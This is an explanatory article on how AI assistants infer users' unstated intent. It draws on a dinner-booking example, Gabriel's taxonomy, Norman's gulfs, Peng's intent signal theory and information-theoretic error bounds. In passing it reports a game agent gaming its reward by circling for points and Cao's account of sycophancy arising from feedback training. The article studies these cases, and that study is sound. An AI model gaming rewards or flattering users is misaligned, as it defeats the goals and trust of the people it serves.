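# How User Intent Is Conveyed to AI Systems Beyond the Prompt

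## What is a user's intent, and why does a prompt carry only part of it?

User intent is the goal a person has in mind when they ask an AI system for something. Most people make the request by typing a prompt, which is ordinary text that a language model takes as input, and they rarely state their whole goal in it. To serve them well, the system has to get the rest from elsewhere. It may use what people generally want, the person's earlier instructions, stored memories, files, the contents of a screen, or past choices and corrections. It may also ask the person. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology, linguistics and AI safety have studied parts of this problem, often under different names.

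Suppose a user types "book dinner for two on Friday" into an assistant that can make reservations. The guest is vegetarian, and the user would like a quiet, moderately priced restaurant where the two of them can talk, but doesn't mention any of this. The assistant finds a popular steakhouse with a free table at eight, books it and reports success.

A request involves three things, which formal models divide further into four. The *latent intent* is the goal the user holds, which no system can observe directly. The *message* is what the user explicitly sends, here six words. The *output* is what the system produces, here a reservation. The steakhouse booking fits the message but not the intent. If the assistant had happened to choose a quiet Indian restaurant with a long vegetarian menu, the output would have fitted the intent by luck, since nothing in the message favoured that choice. If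 it had booked Thursday because the user's calendar showed the guest flying home on Friday morning, it would have departed from the message but might still have served the intent, unless the user knew that the flight had moved. This prompt is *underspecified*, meaning that it fits several outputs but the user would accept only some of them.

In *A Framework for Designing Human-Computer Communication Interfaces*, the computer scientist Elena Glassman describes the exchange between a person and a system as a loop. The person forms an intent and expresses it, the system infers what they meant and gives feedback, and the person then revises the expression or the intent itself. Only the person can decide when the system has understood, because nobody else has comparable access to their goals and circumstances.

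### Instructions, intentions, preferences and interests

"What the user wants" can mean several things, and an assistant would behave differently under each. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) lists six things an AI system could follow: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

An instruction is what the user tells the system to do, and the steakhouse booking follows it. Gabriel worries that systems will take instructions too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent rewarded in training for a high score circled endlessly to collect points and never finished the race.

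A user's intention is what they meant by the instruction. Gabriel thinks that to grasp it, a system may need a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. He calls the difference between what a user says and what they mean the "instruction-intention gap", and most work on prompts is an attempt to close it.

His list includes two kinds of preference. Revealed preferences are those a person's behaviour shows. If the user's last ten bookings were all at steakhouses, their revealed preference is for steak, but that doesn't help when Friday's guest is vegetarian. Informed preferences are what the person would want if they were rational and knew the relevant facts, such as that there are building works next door to the restaurant they have in mind. An interest is whatever is objectively good for the person. Saving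 the money and getting an early night may be in the user's interest, but an assistant that cancelled dinner for that reason would not be acting on the user's intent. Values concern what the system morally ought to do. They would rule out, for example, getting the table by impersonating another customer.

Below, latent intent means the intention in Gabriel's list, but includes what the user leaves unexpressed. Gabriel speaks of *expressed* intentions, and the user making the dinner request has expressed little of theirs. Preferences still matter, both as part of what the user intends (a quiet room) and as evidence about it. Interests and values bear on the separate question of whether a system should act on an intent it has understood correctly. Gabriel thinks there may be reasons to limit the role of intentions, since people can intend things that are misinformed or harmful.

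Developers do not always distinguish what users prefer from what benefits them or reflects their values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that existing efforts to align AI systems rely heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want, although a person may click on something that neither benefits them nor reflects their values.

Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, Gabriel notes that intentions are typically partial plans, whose details people fill in as they go. So latent intent is usually not a complete list of requirements hidden in the user's head. A user may firmly intend a quiet dinner and have no view on whether the table is by the window.

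### Why people leave things out

People cannot put some of what they want into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and the unspoken part is usually called tacit knowledge. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure some of what gets lost. They used records of maths tutoring for first- to fifth-grade pupils. Each record ended with a pupil's mistake and two replies to it, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their account of their own thinking into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the records to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and had it write an alternative guide based on what the experts had actually done.

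They then had GPT-4o reply to 122 new mistakes using one guide or the other. Replies based on the experts' behaviour scored 0.246 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 10, than replies based on the experts' own account. In a second experiment, 456 people who had never tutored maths wrote replies, some with a guide and some without. The gap between these novices and the experts was 0.517 points smaller with the guide drawn from behaviour than with the experts' own account. Most of the difference lay in manner. The guide drawn from behaviour told tutors to acknowledge the pupil's effort first and end with encouragement. In the experts' account, encouragement was one of ten options under a single step.

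The effects are modest, and GPT-4o did the scoring. The three-step format may also have handicapped the experts, because GPT-4o's advantage over them in the first experiment was no longer statistically significant when its own guide was also limited to three steps. But format cannot fully explain the advantage. A free-form guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing the records of behaviour did no better than the experts' account, so access to those records made the difference.

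The parallel with tutoring is inexact, because tutoring skill is know-how and a diner's idea of "quiet" is a want. But the difficulty looks similar, since the user would recognise the right room on walking in and would struggle to specify it in advance. People may also fill such gaps wrongly. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* cites evidence that clinical experts who teach recall only about 30% of the decisions they make automatically, and so may rely on faulty assumptions when they explain a procedure. A user's stated requirement could be wrong for the same reason.

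The vegetarian guest is a different case because the user could easily have typed "vegetarian". A second weakness is that people overestimate how well others understand them. Keysar and Henly (2002) tested this in *Speakers' Overestimation of Their Effectiveness* with 40 pairs of participants, each made up of a speaker and a listener. The speaker had to convey a set meaning for each of 16 sentences, 12 with ambiguous grammar ("Angela killed the man with the gun") and four with an ambiguous word. After each sentence, the speaker turned away to avoid clues from the listener's face and estimated whether the listener had understood.

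Speakers thought listeners had understood them 72% of the time, but listeners had understood 61% of the time. Most of the speakers' errors were overestimates. According to the essay *Illusion of Transparency*, speakers believed they had been understood in 46% of the cases where the listener had misunderstood, but doubted it in only 12% of the cases where the listener had understood. (The student newspaper Chicago Maroon reported instead that 46% of apparent successes were really failures. That does not fit the totals, but the essay's version does, since 88% of 61% plus 46% of 39% is about 72%.) Listeners were just as confident when they were wrong, so speakers had little warning.

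Knowing the intended meaning is not enough to produce the bias. Keysar and Henly told 37 other people what the speakers meant and played them the recordings, and these overhearers estimated the success rate at 56%. Keysar's explanation is that speaking takes mental effort, and that speakers are aware of the pauses and stresses they add and overestimate how much these convey.

This finding may carry over only partly to typed prompts. The speakers knew in advance that every sentence was ambiguous. Users get no such warning, which ought to make overestimation more common, but typing also has no intonation to be overconfident about. The university's news release, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, reports that overestimation was less common with ambiguous words than with ambiguous grammar, perhaps because speakers saw that tone of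 voice could not help. Typed prompts are closer to the case of ambiguous words. The dinner request is also more incomplete than ambiguous, and the study did not test how people choose what to mention, because the experimenters supplied the sentences.

Hospital handoffs are a closer match in that respect. A University of Chicago research page describes interns handing off patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not identify the information that the departing intern considered most important, even though the interns thought the handoffs had gone well.

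Finally, a user may not have decided yet, in which case there is nothing to convey until they have seen some options.

### The gulfs between a person and a machine

Designers have had terms for some of this since the 1980s, when the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described two gulfs that anyone using a machine has to cross. The gulf of execution is the problem of working out how to make the machine do what you want. The gulf of evaluation is the problem of telling afterwards whether it did. On a booking website, the user crosses the first by finding the date picker and filters, and the second by reading the confirmation page.

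Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interactive AI Alignment* that users of older interfaces pick an operation, whereas users of AI describe an outcome and the system works out how to reach it. This saves the user a good deal of work, but an empty text field lacks some of the help that older interfaces provide. Menus and icons show people what a system can do, and a booking form with a box for dietary requirements reminds the user to mention a guest's needs.

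*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that prompting a language model creates a gulf of its own. The *gulf of envisioning* is the distance between what the user first has in mind and a prompt that anticipates what the model could do with it. Norman had divided the use of a machine into seven stages, from setting a goal to judging the result. Designers mostly took the second stage, forming an intention, for granted, since nobody needs to know much about why a person clicks "Bold". With a language model, the user types out the intention itself, so a vague intention makes a vague request. The paper splits the gulf into three difficulties: knowing what the task should be, how to word it, and what to expect of the result in order to judge it.

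In their example, the prompt "Write a toast for Taylor" will get a toast. A better prompt would say that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, and ask for a warm toast of about five minutes that includes a joke and wishes Taylor well on the golf course. To write that prompt, the user has to do a fair amount of the planning they hoped to hand over.

Starting with a vague prompt and correcting the result isn't always enough either, because people tend to fixate on the first solution they see and make small adjustments to it. When shown the steakhouse, the user may ask for a later table instead of a different restaurant. Subramonyam and colleagues base this account on earlier cognitive science and a close study of three existing interfaces, so it explains why prompting is hard but doesn't measure the effect of each difficulty. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language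 Models* (2026) also discusses the gulf and concludes that addressing it requires both interfaces that make models easier to steer and models that understand users better.

### What the model does with the words

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which may be a whole word or part of one. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the system selects one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Developers then use two more kinds of training to turn the model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, they train it on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

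Terry and colleagues describe both as partial remedies for incomplete requests, and both take place before the user arrives. They can help a model fill in a *public detail*, an unstated requirement that it can guess from what people usually want. Friday dinner probably means the evening, and most people would prefer not to spend a lot on it. The guest's diet is a *private detail*, specific to this user, and training on other people's requests cannot supply it. It can influence the booking only if it is part of the model's input. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) makes the same point about AI tools for software, whose results cannot reflect context the tools can't access.

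*Side information* is anything besides the message that the system can use to infer the user's intent. Signals of intent differ in when they become available and in whether the user sends them on purpose or reveals them unintentionally while doing something else.

| When | Sent on purpose | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Standing instructions, meaning guidance for many requests at once ("my partner is vegetarian"); facts the user asked the system to remember | Past bookings, calendar entries, emails and files |
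| During the request | The message; an attached example; a setting or filter; an answer to a question | The page open on the screen; location; time of day |
| After the output | A correction; a rating; an edit meant as guidance | Implicit feedback, meaning a reaction that shows satisfaction or its absence without being a rating: rephrasing the request, quietly cancelling the table |

A signal sent on purpose can still need interpretation. If a user attaches a photograph of a restaurant they once enjoyed, the system has to work out whether they had the lighting, the food or the price in mind. Leaked signals take no effort from the user, but they come from actions taken for other reasons. For example, those ten steakhouse bookings may all have been for clients.

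### Which aspects of intent existing systems address

In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 papers that each present an interactive AI system. The papers appeared in eleven human-computer interaction venues between January 2016 and August 2026. Ram and colleagues define intent as the condition that a user's desire or intention places on what the system should bring about. The review covers only open-ended creative work such as writing, coding and design, so a booking assistant would probably have fallen outside it. It gives a broad picture of what researchers have built, though it mostly reports tendencies without counts.

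They sort the systems by six aspects of intent. One is the level at which the user expresses it, which may be an end state ("a good dinner"), a concrete operation ("filter by price") or a physical movement for the system to copy. Most of the systems combine the first two levels, with the user stating an outcome and the system translating it into settings or steps.

For the dinner request, the most relevant aspect is what a system assumes about the details the user left out. In the first kind of gap, any reasonable choice will do, as with the table by the window. In the second, the user has a definite answer but hasn't conveyed it, as with the vegetarian guest. In the third, the user has no answer yet but will care once the options appear, as may be the case with the cuisine. When designers assume that any choice will do, they tend to have the system fill in a default or show the open settings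 for the user to adjust. When they assume the user has an unstated answer, they tend to have it propose an interpretation for the user to confirm or correct. When they assume the user has no answer yet, they tend to have it offer candidates.

A system books the steakhouse when it treats the second kind of gap as the first. Ram and colleagues find that systems for open details and unformed wishes make up a large part of their sample, so designers in this field have concentrated less on conveying requirements that the user has settled but not stated.

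Intent may be explicit, or the system may have to infer it from an example or from behaviour. It may also come from the user, the system or both. The most common pattern is for both to contribute, typically with the system suggesting and the user choosing, but few systems record who contributed what. Ram and colleagues warn that over repeated exchanges users can come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea.

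A fifth aspect is how long an intent lasts. It may apply for one turn, lose influence over time, or hold until the user revises it. Many systems store intent in some lasting form, but they rarely let the user access it directly and apply it to other work.

The last aspect is commitment, on which the review found almost nothing. Nearly every system acts on a passing thought as if it were a firm decision. In a drafting tool, the user may just have to discard a paragraph. But an assistant that makes reservations could take "maybe that new Italian place?" as an instruction to book a table, and some restaurants charge for cancelling.

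## Can intent, message and output be separated formally?

When the assistant books the steakhouse, the user may have said too little, or the assistant may have guessed badly or ignored something the user did say. A formal model is useful if it can distinguish these faults and measure each one.

The usual starting point is Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication. A sender encodes a message as a signal, the signal passes through a channel that may distort it, and a receiver decodes it. Shannon's mathematics measures how uncertain the receiver remains about what the sender transmitted. But *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) points out that two people can receive the same signal perfectly and still give it different meanings. All six words of the dinner request reached the assistant intact, so applying Shannon's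 tools to it means starting a step earlier, with the goal behind the words.

### Four objects and two assumptions

Gang Peng's *Intent Signal Theory* (2026) formally separates four objects in the simplest case, where a single prompt is followed by a single answer. They are the latent intent, an *intent proxy*, the message (Peng's term is "encoded carrier") and the output. The proxy is an observable stand-in for the intent, such as a written list of requirements. Peng needs it because nobody can score an output against a goal they can't observe.

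For the dinner request, the list might include Friday, two people, vegetarian food, quiet, and a moderate price. If whoever wrote the list left out the user's dislike of live music, a restaurant with a jazz trio would score no lower. All of Peng's scores compare the prompt or the output with the proxy, so none measures how far the proxy is from the latent intent.

The theory rests on two assumptions. Peng assumes that the user has a goal before writing the prompt and that it stays fixed during the exchange, which is not true of a user who is still deciding. He also assumes that one can break the proxy into a finite list of weighted parts. The modeller chooses the parts and could, for instance, split "quiet" into music and table spacing. Peng doesn't present either assumption as self-evident, and thinks we should use the theory's predictions to judge whether they are good enough.

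### Scoring the dinner booking

Each part of the proxy has a weight *w* for its importance to the task, and the weights add up to 1. An encoding mask *m* is 1 if the prompt states that part and 0 if it doesn't. The *encoding loss* is the share of the weighted intent that the prompt leaves out:

L = 1 − Σ w·m

Two further scores describe the output, and both run from 0 to 1. *Structural recovery*, *r*, is the degree to which the output fills a slot at all, whatever it puts there. *Fidelity recovery*, *f*, is the degree to which the content is what the user wanted. Peng adds up each score using the weights, and defines *intent drift* as the shortfall in fidelity:

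D = 1 − Σ w·f

Suppose the steakhouse is moderately priced but loud, and has nothing for a vegetarian.

| Detail | Weight (w) | Stated in the prompt (m) | Slot filled (r) | As the user wanted (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two people | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vegetarian food | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quiet | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate price | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted total | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

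The prompt covers 0.3 of the weighted intent, so the encoding loss is 0.7. Structural recovery is perfect, fidelity is 0.4 and drift is 0.6. Peng calls this combination of high structural recovery and low fidelity a *structural-fidelity split*. In his own example, a user with enterprise clients in mind asks for a competitive analysis of a product and gets a polished analysis of the consumer market.

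The definitions also relate loss to drift, which makes it possible to separate what the user left out from what the system got wrong. When each detail is simply right or wrong, drift equals the encoding loss, minus the weight of the unstated details the system got right, plus the weight of the stated details it got wrong. Here that is 0.7 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.6. If the assistant had also wrongly booked Thursday, drift would have risen to 0.8, and the extra 0.2 would have been the assistant's fault alone.

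Structural recovery means little for a booking, because every restaurant has a menu, a price level and a noise level, so any reservation fills every slot. It is more useful for documents, since a report may or may not contain a section on its audience.

The weighted sum is a more serious problem because it lets a quiet room make up for a lack of vegetarian food. A restaurant that met every requirement except the vegetarian one would score 0.6 for fidelity, well above the steakhouse, although the guest could not eat at either. An essential requirement needs a stricter rule, such as a score of zero for any output that breaks it.

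It is also unclear where the weights should come from. Peng suggests estimating them by *ablation*, which means removing one part at a time from a complete prompt and measuring how much worse the output gets. But this measures how much the output depends on stating that part, which may differ from how much the user cares about it. If a model sets dinner in the evening by default, removing the word "evening" would not make the output worse, so the method would give the time of day a weight of about zero.

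### The theorem of irreversible intent loss

Peng's main theoretical claim is about private details, which are details a model cannot predict from its training data. A detail can be public for one model and private for another.

The claim uses two quantities from Shannon's theory. The *entropy* of an unknown *v*, written H(v), is the average uncertainty about it, measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. The *mutual information* between *v* and a prompt *P*, written I(v; P), is the average amount by which seeing the prompt reduces that uncertainty.

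The theorem depends on the *data processing inequality*, a standard result that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Suppose the guest's diet *v* can affect the output *O* only through the prompt *P*. Then I(v; O) ≤ I(v; P). To prove this, count the information that the prompt and output together give about the diet, taking them in either order:

I(v; P, O) = I(v; P) + I(v; O | P)

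I(v; P, O) = I(v; O) + I(v; P | O)

The vertical bar means "given". The output adds no information about the diet for someone who has already read the prompt, so I(v; O | P) is zero. The last term, I(v; P | O), is never negative. Since the two lines are equal, I(v; P) must be at least as large as I(v; O).

Peng's *theorem of irreversible intent loss* applies this to a single missing detail, *v*, under three conditions. First, the model has only the prompt *P* and what it learned in training (its prior, *M*), with no memory, retrieved documents or earlier turns. Second, the prompt does not state the detail. Third, the detail is private, meaning that *P* and *M* together carry almost no information about it, which Peng writes as I(v; P, M) ≈ 0. The proof has four steps.

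1. The model computes its output from *P* and *M* alone, so the diet can affect the output only through them.
2. By the data processing inequality, I(v; O) ≤ I(v; P, M).
3. By the third condition, the right-hand side is about zero.
4. Therefore I(v; O) is about zero as well.

If many users typed the same dinner request, the bookings for those with vegetarian guests would look like everyone else's. The model can do no better than fill the gap with a standard value, which Peng calls "generic substitution". The second step holds for any method of processing, so a larger model with the same inputs faces the same limit. Peng accepts that better models will turn some private details into public ones, but not those that are truly particular to one person.

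### How much of the conclusion is in the assumptions?

The third condition already contains nearly all of the conclusion. It assumes that the model's inputs contain almost no information about the diet, and the conclusion is that its output contains almost none either. The inequality that connects them does show that even a very clever model couldn't work out the diet from inputs that don't reflect it. But it can't identify which details are private for which models, which a designer would want to know and only measurement can settle. In *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (2026), an earlier paper that uses the same chain of reasoning, Peng notes that he did not compute any information-theoretic quantities from the data.

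Even "about zero" information can improve the assistant's guess. Suppose half of all guests are vegetarian, and the prompt contains a tenth of a bit of information about whether this one is. That can be enough to raise the accuracy of the guess from 50% to about 68%. The figure comes from Fano's inequality, which converts leftover uncertainty into a minimum error rate, and which Xie derives in lectures on information theory. A passing remark that the guest runs an animal sanctuary might well provide that much information, even though the encoding mask would still mark "vegetarian" as unstated.

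Peng's definition of a private detail also doesn't match the formula for it. Almost everyone who asks for dinner wants it in the evening, so there is hardly any uncertainty about the time of day for the prompt to remove, and the mutual information is close to zero, just as it is for the diet. Yet the model will nearly always get the time of day right. The uncertainty that remains after the model has read the prompt, H(v | P, M), is small for the time of day and larger for the diet. Peng's verbal definition captures this difference because it is about predictability, but the condition in the theorem does not.

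For the same reason, the theorem allows for a model that is usually right. If one guest in ten is vegetarian, an assistant that never considers diet will be right about the other nine. The theorem limits how far the model can improve on the best standard guess, which may be good or bad.

An assistant also does not always need to recover a detail to satisfy it. A quiet Indian restaurant with a long vegetarian menu would suit both the guest and most people who eat meat. An assistant that always booked places like that would score full marks on the guest's diet without having any information about it. Missing information does the most harm where the possible wants conflict, such as when one user wants a quiet room and another wants a lively one.

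### What side information adds

The loss is irreversible only while the inputs stay the same. The effect of adding side information *S* follows from the same rule that proved the data processing inequality:

I(v; P, S) = I(v; P) + I(v; S | P)

The total information about the missing detail is what the prompt provides plus what the side information adds once the prompt is known. The data processing inequality still holds, but the output can now contain at most this larger total of information about the detail.

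Suppose the guest is equally likely to have no dietary restriction, to eat only halal food, to be vegetarian or to be vegan. The uncertainty is then 2 bits, and the prompt doesn't reduce it. A note in the user's contacts records only whether the guest eats meat, which halves the possibilities either way and leaves 1 bit. Asking the user resolves the remaining bit.

| What the assistant has | Information about the diet | Uncertainty left | Chance that its best guess is right |
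|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1 in 4 |
| The prompt and the note | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 in 2 |
| The prompt, the note and the user's answer | 2 bits | 0 bits | Certain |

The value of a piece of side information depends on what else the system has. If the prompt already includes "vegetarian", a note with the same information adds nothing. In other cases, the prompt and the side information are more useful together than separately. Suppose the user's contacts show that Tom is vegetarian and Priya is not. If either of them might be coming to dinner, the contacts alone don't determine whether the restaurant needs vegetarian options. Tom's name alone doesn't either. But if the user types "book dinner with Tom on Friday", the system can combine the name with the note and choose a restaurant that has them.

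These quantities are upper limits for a system that interprets everything correctly. A real assistant may overlook the note or misread it.

Bits also measure uncertainty, not importance. If one guest in ten is vegetarian, learning whether a particular guest is provides slightly less than half a bit on average. Learning which of eight equally likely tables the user would prefer provides 3 bits, though the user may hardly care. Peng's weights represent importance and his theorem concerns information, but he gives no formula that combines them. A system deciding which gap to fill first would need to know both how likely it is to get a detail wrong and how much the mistake would matter.

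### Two other channel models

Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, also work with four objects, but they place the extra one on the machine's side. The user has a latent task and writes a prompt. The system interprets, shortens or filters the prompt into an "internal context", then produces the output from that. They don't claim that a language model physically contains these stages. If the user types "vegetarian" and the system drops the word while summarising a long conversation, the failure occurs between the prompt and the internal context, a step that Peng's chain doesn't separate out.

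Mguni and colleagues list four conditions for a prompt to work perfectly. The system's idea of a good answer has to match the user's. Some prompt has to exist that would produce the right output. The prompts that users actually write have to distinguish their task from every other. And the system's rewriting has to preserve that distinction. Separating these conditions helps with diagnosis because the remedies differ. For example, a clearer prompt will not fix an assistant that favours restaurants that pay it a commission.

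They then prove a lower limit on error. Suppose there are K equally likely tasks, and at most B bits of information about the task survive into the internal context. Let δ be the least average error that results from giving one response to two different tasks. In its simplest form, the result is:

average error ≥ δ × (1 − (B + 1) / log₂ K)

Four yes-or-no details about a dinner make 16 possible tasks, and log₂ 16 is 4. The average error is at least 0.75δ if no information about the details gets through, and at least 0.25δ if 2 bits do. At 3 bits the lower bound falls to zero, though some error may remain. The proof requires δ to be greater than zero, so that no single response serves two tasks equally well. This condition sometimes fails, as in the Indian restaurant example.

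A limit above zero may also be very small. In one of their examples, a patient's pain can take any value from 0 to 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. Every value within a band of width 0.1 gets the same number, so no amount of data will let a model determine where in the band the pain falls. But a model that guesses the middle of the band will typically be off by only about 0.03.

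Free text is also much less restrictive than a ten-point scale. The user could have conveyed the guest's diet with one more word, so the capacity of language didn't stop them from mentioning it. For everyday requests, how much people choose to say is likely to matter more than how much a prompt can hold. Mguni and colleagues suggest that images and external memory may ease the limit by supplying more information about the task, although the system still has to compress what it receives.

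*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) models a different signal, the feedback people give when developers train a model. What people want shapes their internal judgement, which shapes the feedback they express, such as a choice between two answers. Each stage has a limited capacity, measured in bits, and the stage with the smaller capacity limits the whole process. In Peng's theory, losses begin when someone puts the intent into words. Cao also allows for an earlier loss, because a person's judgement may not fully reflect what they want. The expert tutors whose own account of their work understated the role of encouragement may be an example of either kind of loss.

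Cao's lower limit has almost the same form as the one from Mguni and colleagues, because both come from Fano's inequality. With M equally likely targets, a capacity of C bits and a score that is either right or wrong, the error rate is at least 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most 1 bit, so with 16 possible targets, a system that relies on one such rating will be wrong at least half the time.

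The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that collecting more labels cannot by itself push the error below the limit. This conclusion applies to Cao's model, in which each target is freshly drawn and the system gets only one piece of feedback about it. If a single user with stable tastes rates twenty restaurants, the ratings can together carry far more than 1 bit. Repetition doesn't help when the user's judgement is off in the same way each time. The proof also assumes that the context gives no clue to which target is right, a weakness it shares with Peng's theorem. When the context is informative, the limit is lower.

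Cao also proposes that once a model has absorbed all the useful information in the feedback, further training can fit only the feedback's quirks, such as a tendency to reward answers that agree with the rater. Cao regards this as consistent with reports of sycophancy, in which models tell people what they want to hear. The paper does not test the idea experimentally and leaves measuring the capacities to future work.

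### What happens when a prompt loses a detail

The closest thing to a measurement is a companion study by the same author, *Dimension-Level Intent Fidelity Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Peng, 2026), which tested what six language models do when a detail is removed from a prompt. The study used 30 tasks in travel planning, business analysis and technical documentation. Each prompt followed Peng's 5W3H format, which has eight headings: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how it should feel. Every task had a complete version and seven others, each missing a different heading other than "what". All six models answered in Chinese, and three also answered in English and Japanese, for a total of 2,880 outputs.

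DeepSeek-V3, also one of the six models under test, judged the outputs and gave each an overall score from 1 to 5 for how well it served the goal. It then scored each output heading by heading against the complete prompt, and Peng combined these marks into a weighted fidelity score. Of the 1,440 Chinese outputs, 25.7% received a perfect overall score but a fidelity score below 0.8. Among the 634 English outputs with complete scores, the share was 58.6%. Peng concludes that overall scores hide failures to deliver what the user wanted.

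The overall score barely distinguishes between outputs, since 84.7% of the Chinese outputs got the maximum. But seven out of eight prompts lacked a heading that the fidelity score still counted. The judge gave its overall score first, and Peng's procedure showed it information in stages. If it hadn't seen the complete prompt by then, it couldn't penalise the absence of a detail that the model had no way to supply.

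Peng also had two people rate 60 of the outputs.

| Outputs | Number | Mean human score | Mean model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect overall score, fidelity below 0.8 | 25 | 3.12 | 5.00 |
| Perfect overall score, fidelity of 0.9 or more | 15 | 3.90 | 5.00 |
| From complete prompts | 10 | 3.90 | 4.90 |
| Overall score of 3 or less | 10 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Peng emphasises that people scored the low-fidelity outputs 1.88 points lower than the model did. People also scored the high-fidelity outputs 1.10 points lower than the model did. Much of the gap therefore reflects stricter marking in general. The low-fidelity outputs did worse than the high-fidelity ones by 0.78 points, which is a better estimate of the effect of the missing details. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the two raters agreed on overall scores no more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.006). Both were research collaborators,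 and one already knew the prompt format. Human and model scores correlated more strongly on fidelity (0.695) than on overall scores (0.251), which supports scoring details separately.

The results of removing details are harder to reconcile with the theory. If most details were private, removing one should reliably lower fidelity, but Peng found support for this in only 17% of the tests in Chinese, 22% in Japanese and none in English. The matching prediction for structure, that removing a heading makes its slot more likely to go missing, held in 78% to 89% of the tests. Peng takes these results as evidence that models restore the structure of a request and miss its content. As he words the predictions, the results look more like evidence that models restore the content and miss the structure.

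He also sorted 2,520 combinations of task, model and missing heading into public (31.5%) and private (68.5%) groups. When the heading was missing, fidelity rose by an average of 0.118 in the public group and fell by an average of 0.061 in the private group. The average change across all combinations was close to zero (about −0.005).

The sorting rule is questionable. Peng counted a detail as public if the fidelity of the *whole* output was at least 0.7 without it. By that rule, if the dinner prompt stated everything except the price and the assistant got only the price wrong, fidelity would be 0.9 and the price would count as public. Peng acknowledges that the classification is partly circular. As a check, he had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 judge from each task's title and subject which details a model could predict. Their labels barely correlated with his (0.157, not statistically significant).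 For locations in travel tasks, his rule counted 85% as public, while the two models labeled only 10% as predictable. Peng attributes this gap to the partial credit that any plausible location earns, which lets a model score well without knowing what the user had in mind.

The study also lacked users with goals of their own. Its sample prompt, for a five-day guide to New York, came from the online platform of Peng's company. The prompt describes the audience as solo travellers, couples, families with older children and small groups of friends, which is unlike one person's private requirements. In *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?*, Peng (2026) used an AI tool to expand short prompts into full 5W3H specifications, and these did as well as the ones people wrote. If a model can generate the details from a short prompt, they are mostly public. The ablation study therefore measures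 how closely an output matches a written specification, which is only part of matching a user's latent intent. A direct test would vary the intent and the wording separately and check which one the outputs follow.

Peng did all of this work within his own research programme, using a prompt format he invented. He declares a competing interest as co-founder of Huizhou Lateni AI Technology, which develops software for writing structured prompts. He has published the data, says the findings have not yet been independently replicated, and calls for others to test them. As of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication.

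*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence that models can fill in public details. The researchers compiled 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They put some of the requirements in the prompt, left the others out and checked which ones the outputs met. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but 22.9% for those that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather.

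Yang and colleagues also found that these guesses were unstable. When a developer replaced one version of a model with the next, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write skimmable outputs when the prompt didn't ask for them. So a public detail can stop being public even if the user and the prompt stay the same.

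Yang and colleagues found that stating more requirements in each prompt, up to 19, also reduced accuracy on those requirements, by as much as 19%. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better. But stating more in a prompt always lowers Peng's encoding loss, whereas it can raise drift if the model then fails to follow some of what was stated.

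## How much of what a user means can a model recover from the wording?

People leave things out of requests partly because they expect the listener to fill them in. Listeners do this by *pragmatic inference*, working out what a speaker meant from what they said, what they could have said instead, and the situation. A listener who hears "book dinner for two on Friday" will assume that the speaker means the coming Friday and wants a restaurant that is open, though the speaker said neither. Language models learn from text written by people who constantly make such inferences, so they can often make them too. But these inferences are less reliable when the user has worded the request carelessly.

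### Cooperation and common ground

The philosopher Paul Grice (1975) gave the standard account in *Logic and Conversation*. He argued that conversation is usually a joint effort in which people expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires. He called this the *cooperative principle* and spelled it out in maxims under four headings. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Under Quality, they should say only what they believe and have evidence for. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant", and Manner covers clarity, brevity and order. Similar expectations hold when people aren't talking. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to pass four, not six.

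Speakers can use these expectations to convey more than they say. In one of Grice's examples, a driver is out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The remark would be irrelevant if the passer-by knew the garage was shut, so the driver can conclude that the passer-by thinks it may be open and selling petrol. Grice calls such an unstated conclusion a *conversational implicature*. The hearer reaches it by assuming that the speaker is cooperating and working out what the speaker must think for the words to fit that assumption. The hearer also relies on the speaker having done nothing to block the conclusion.

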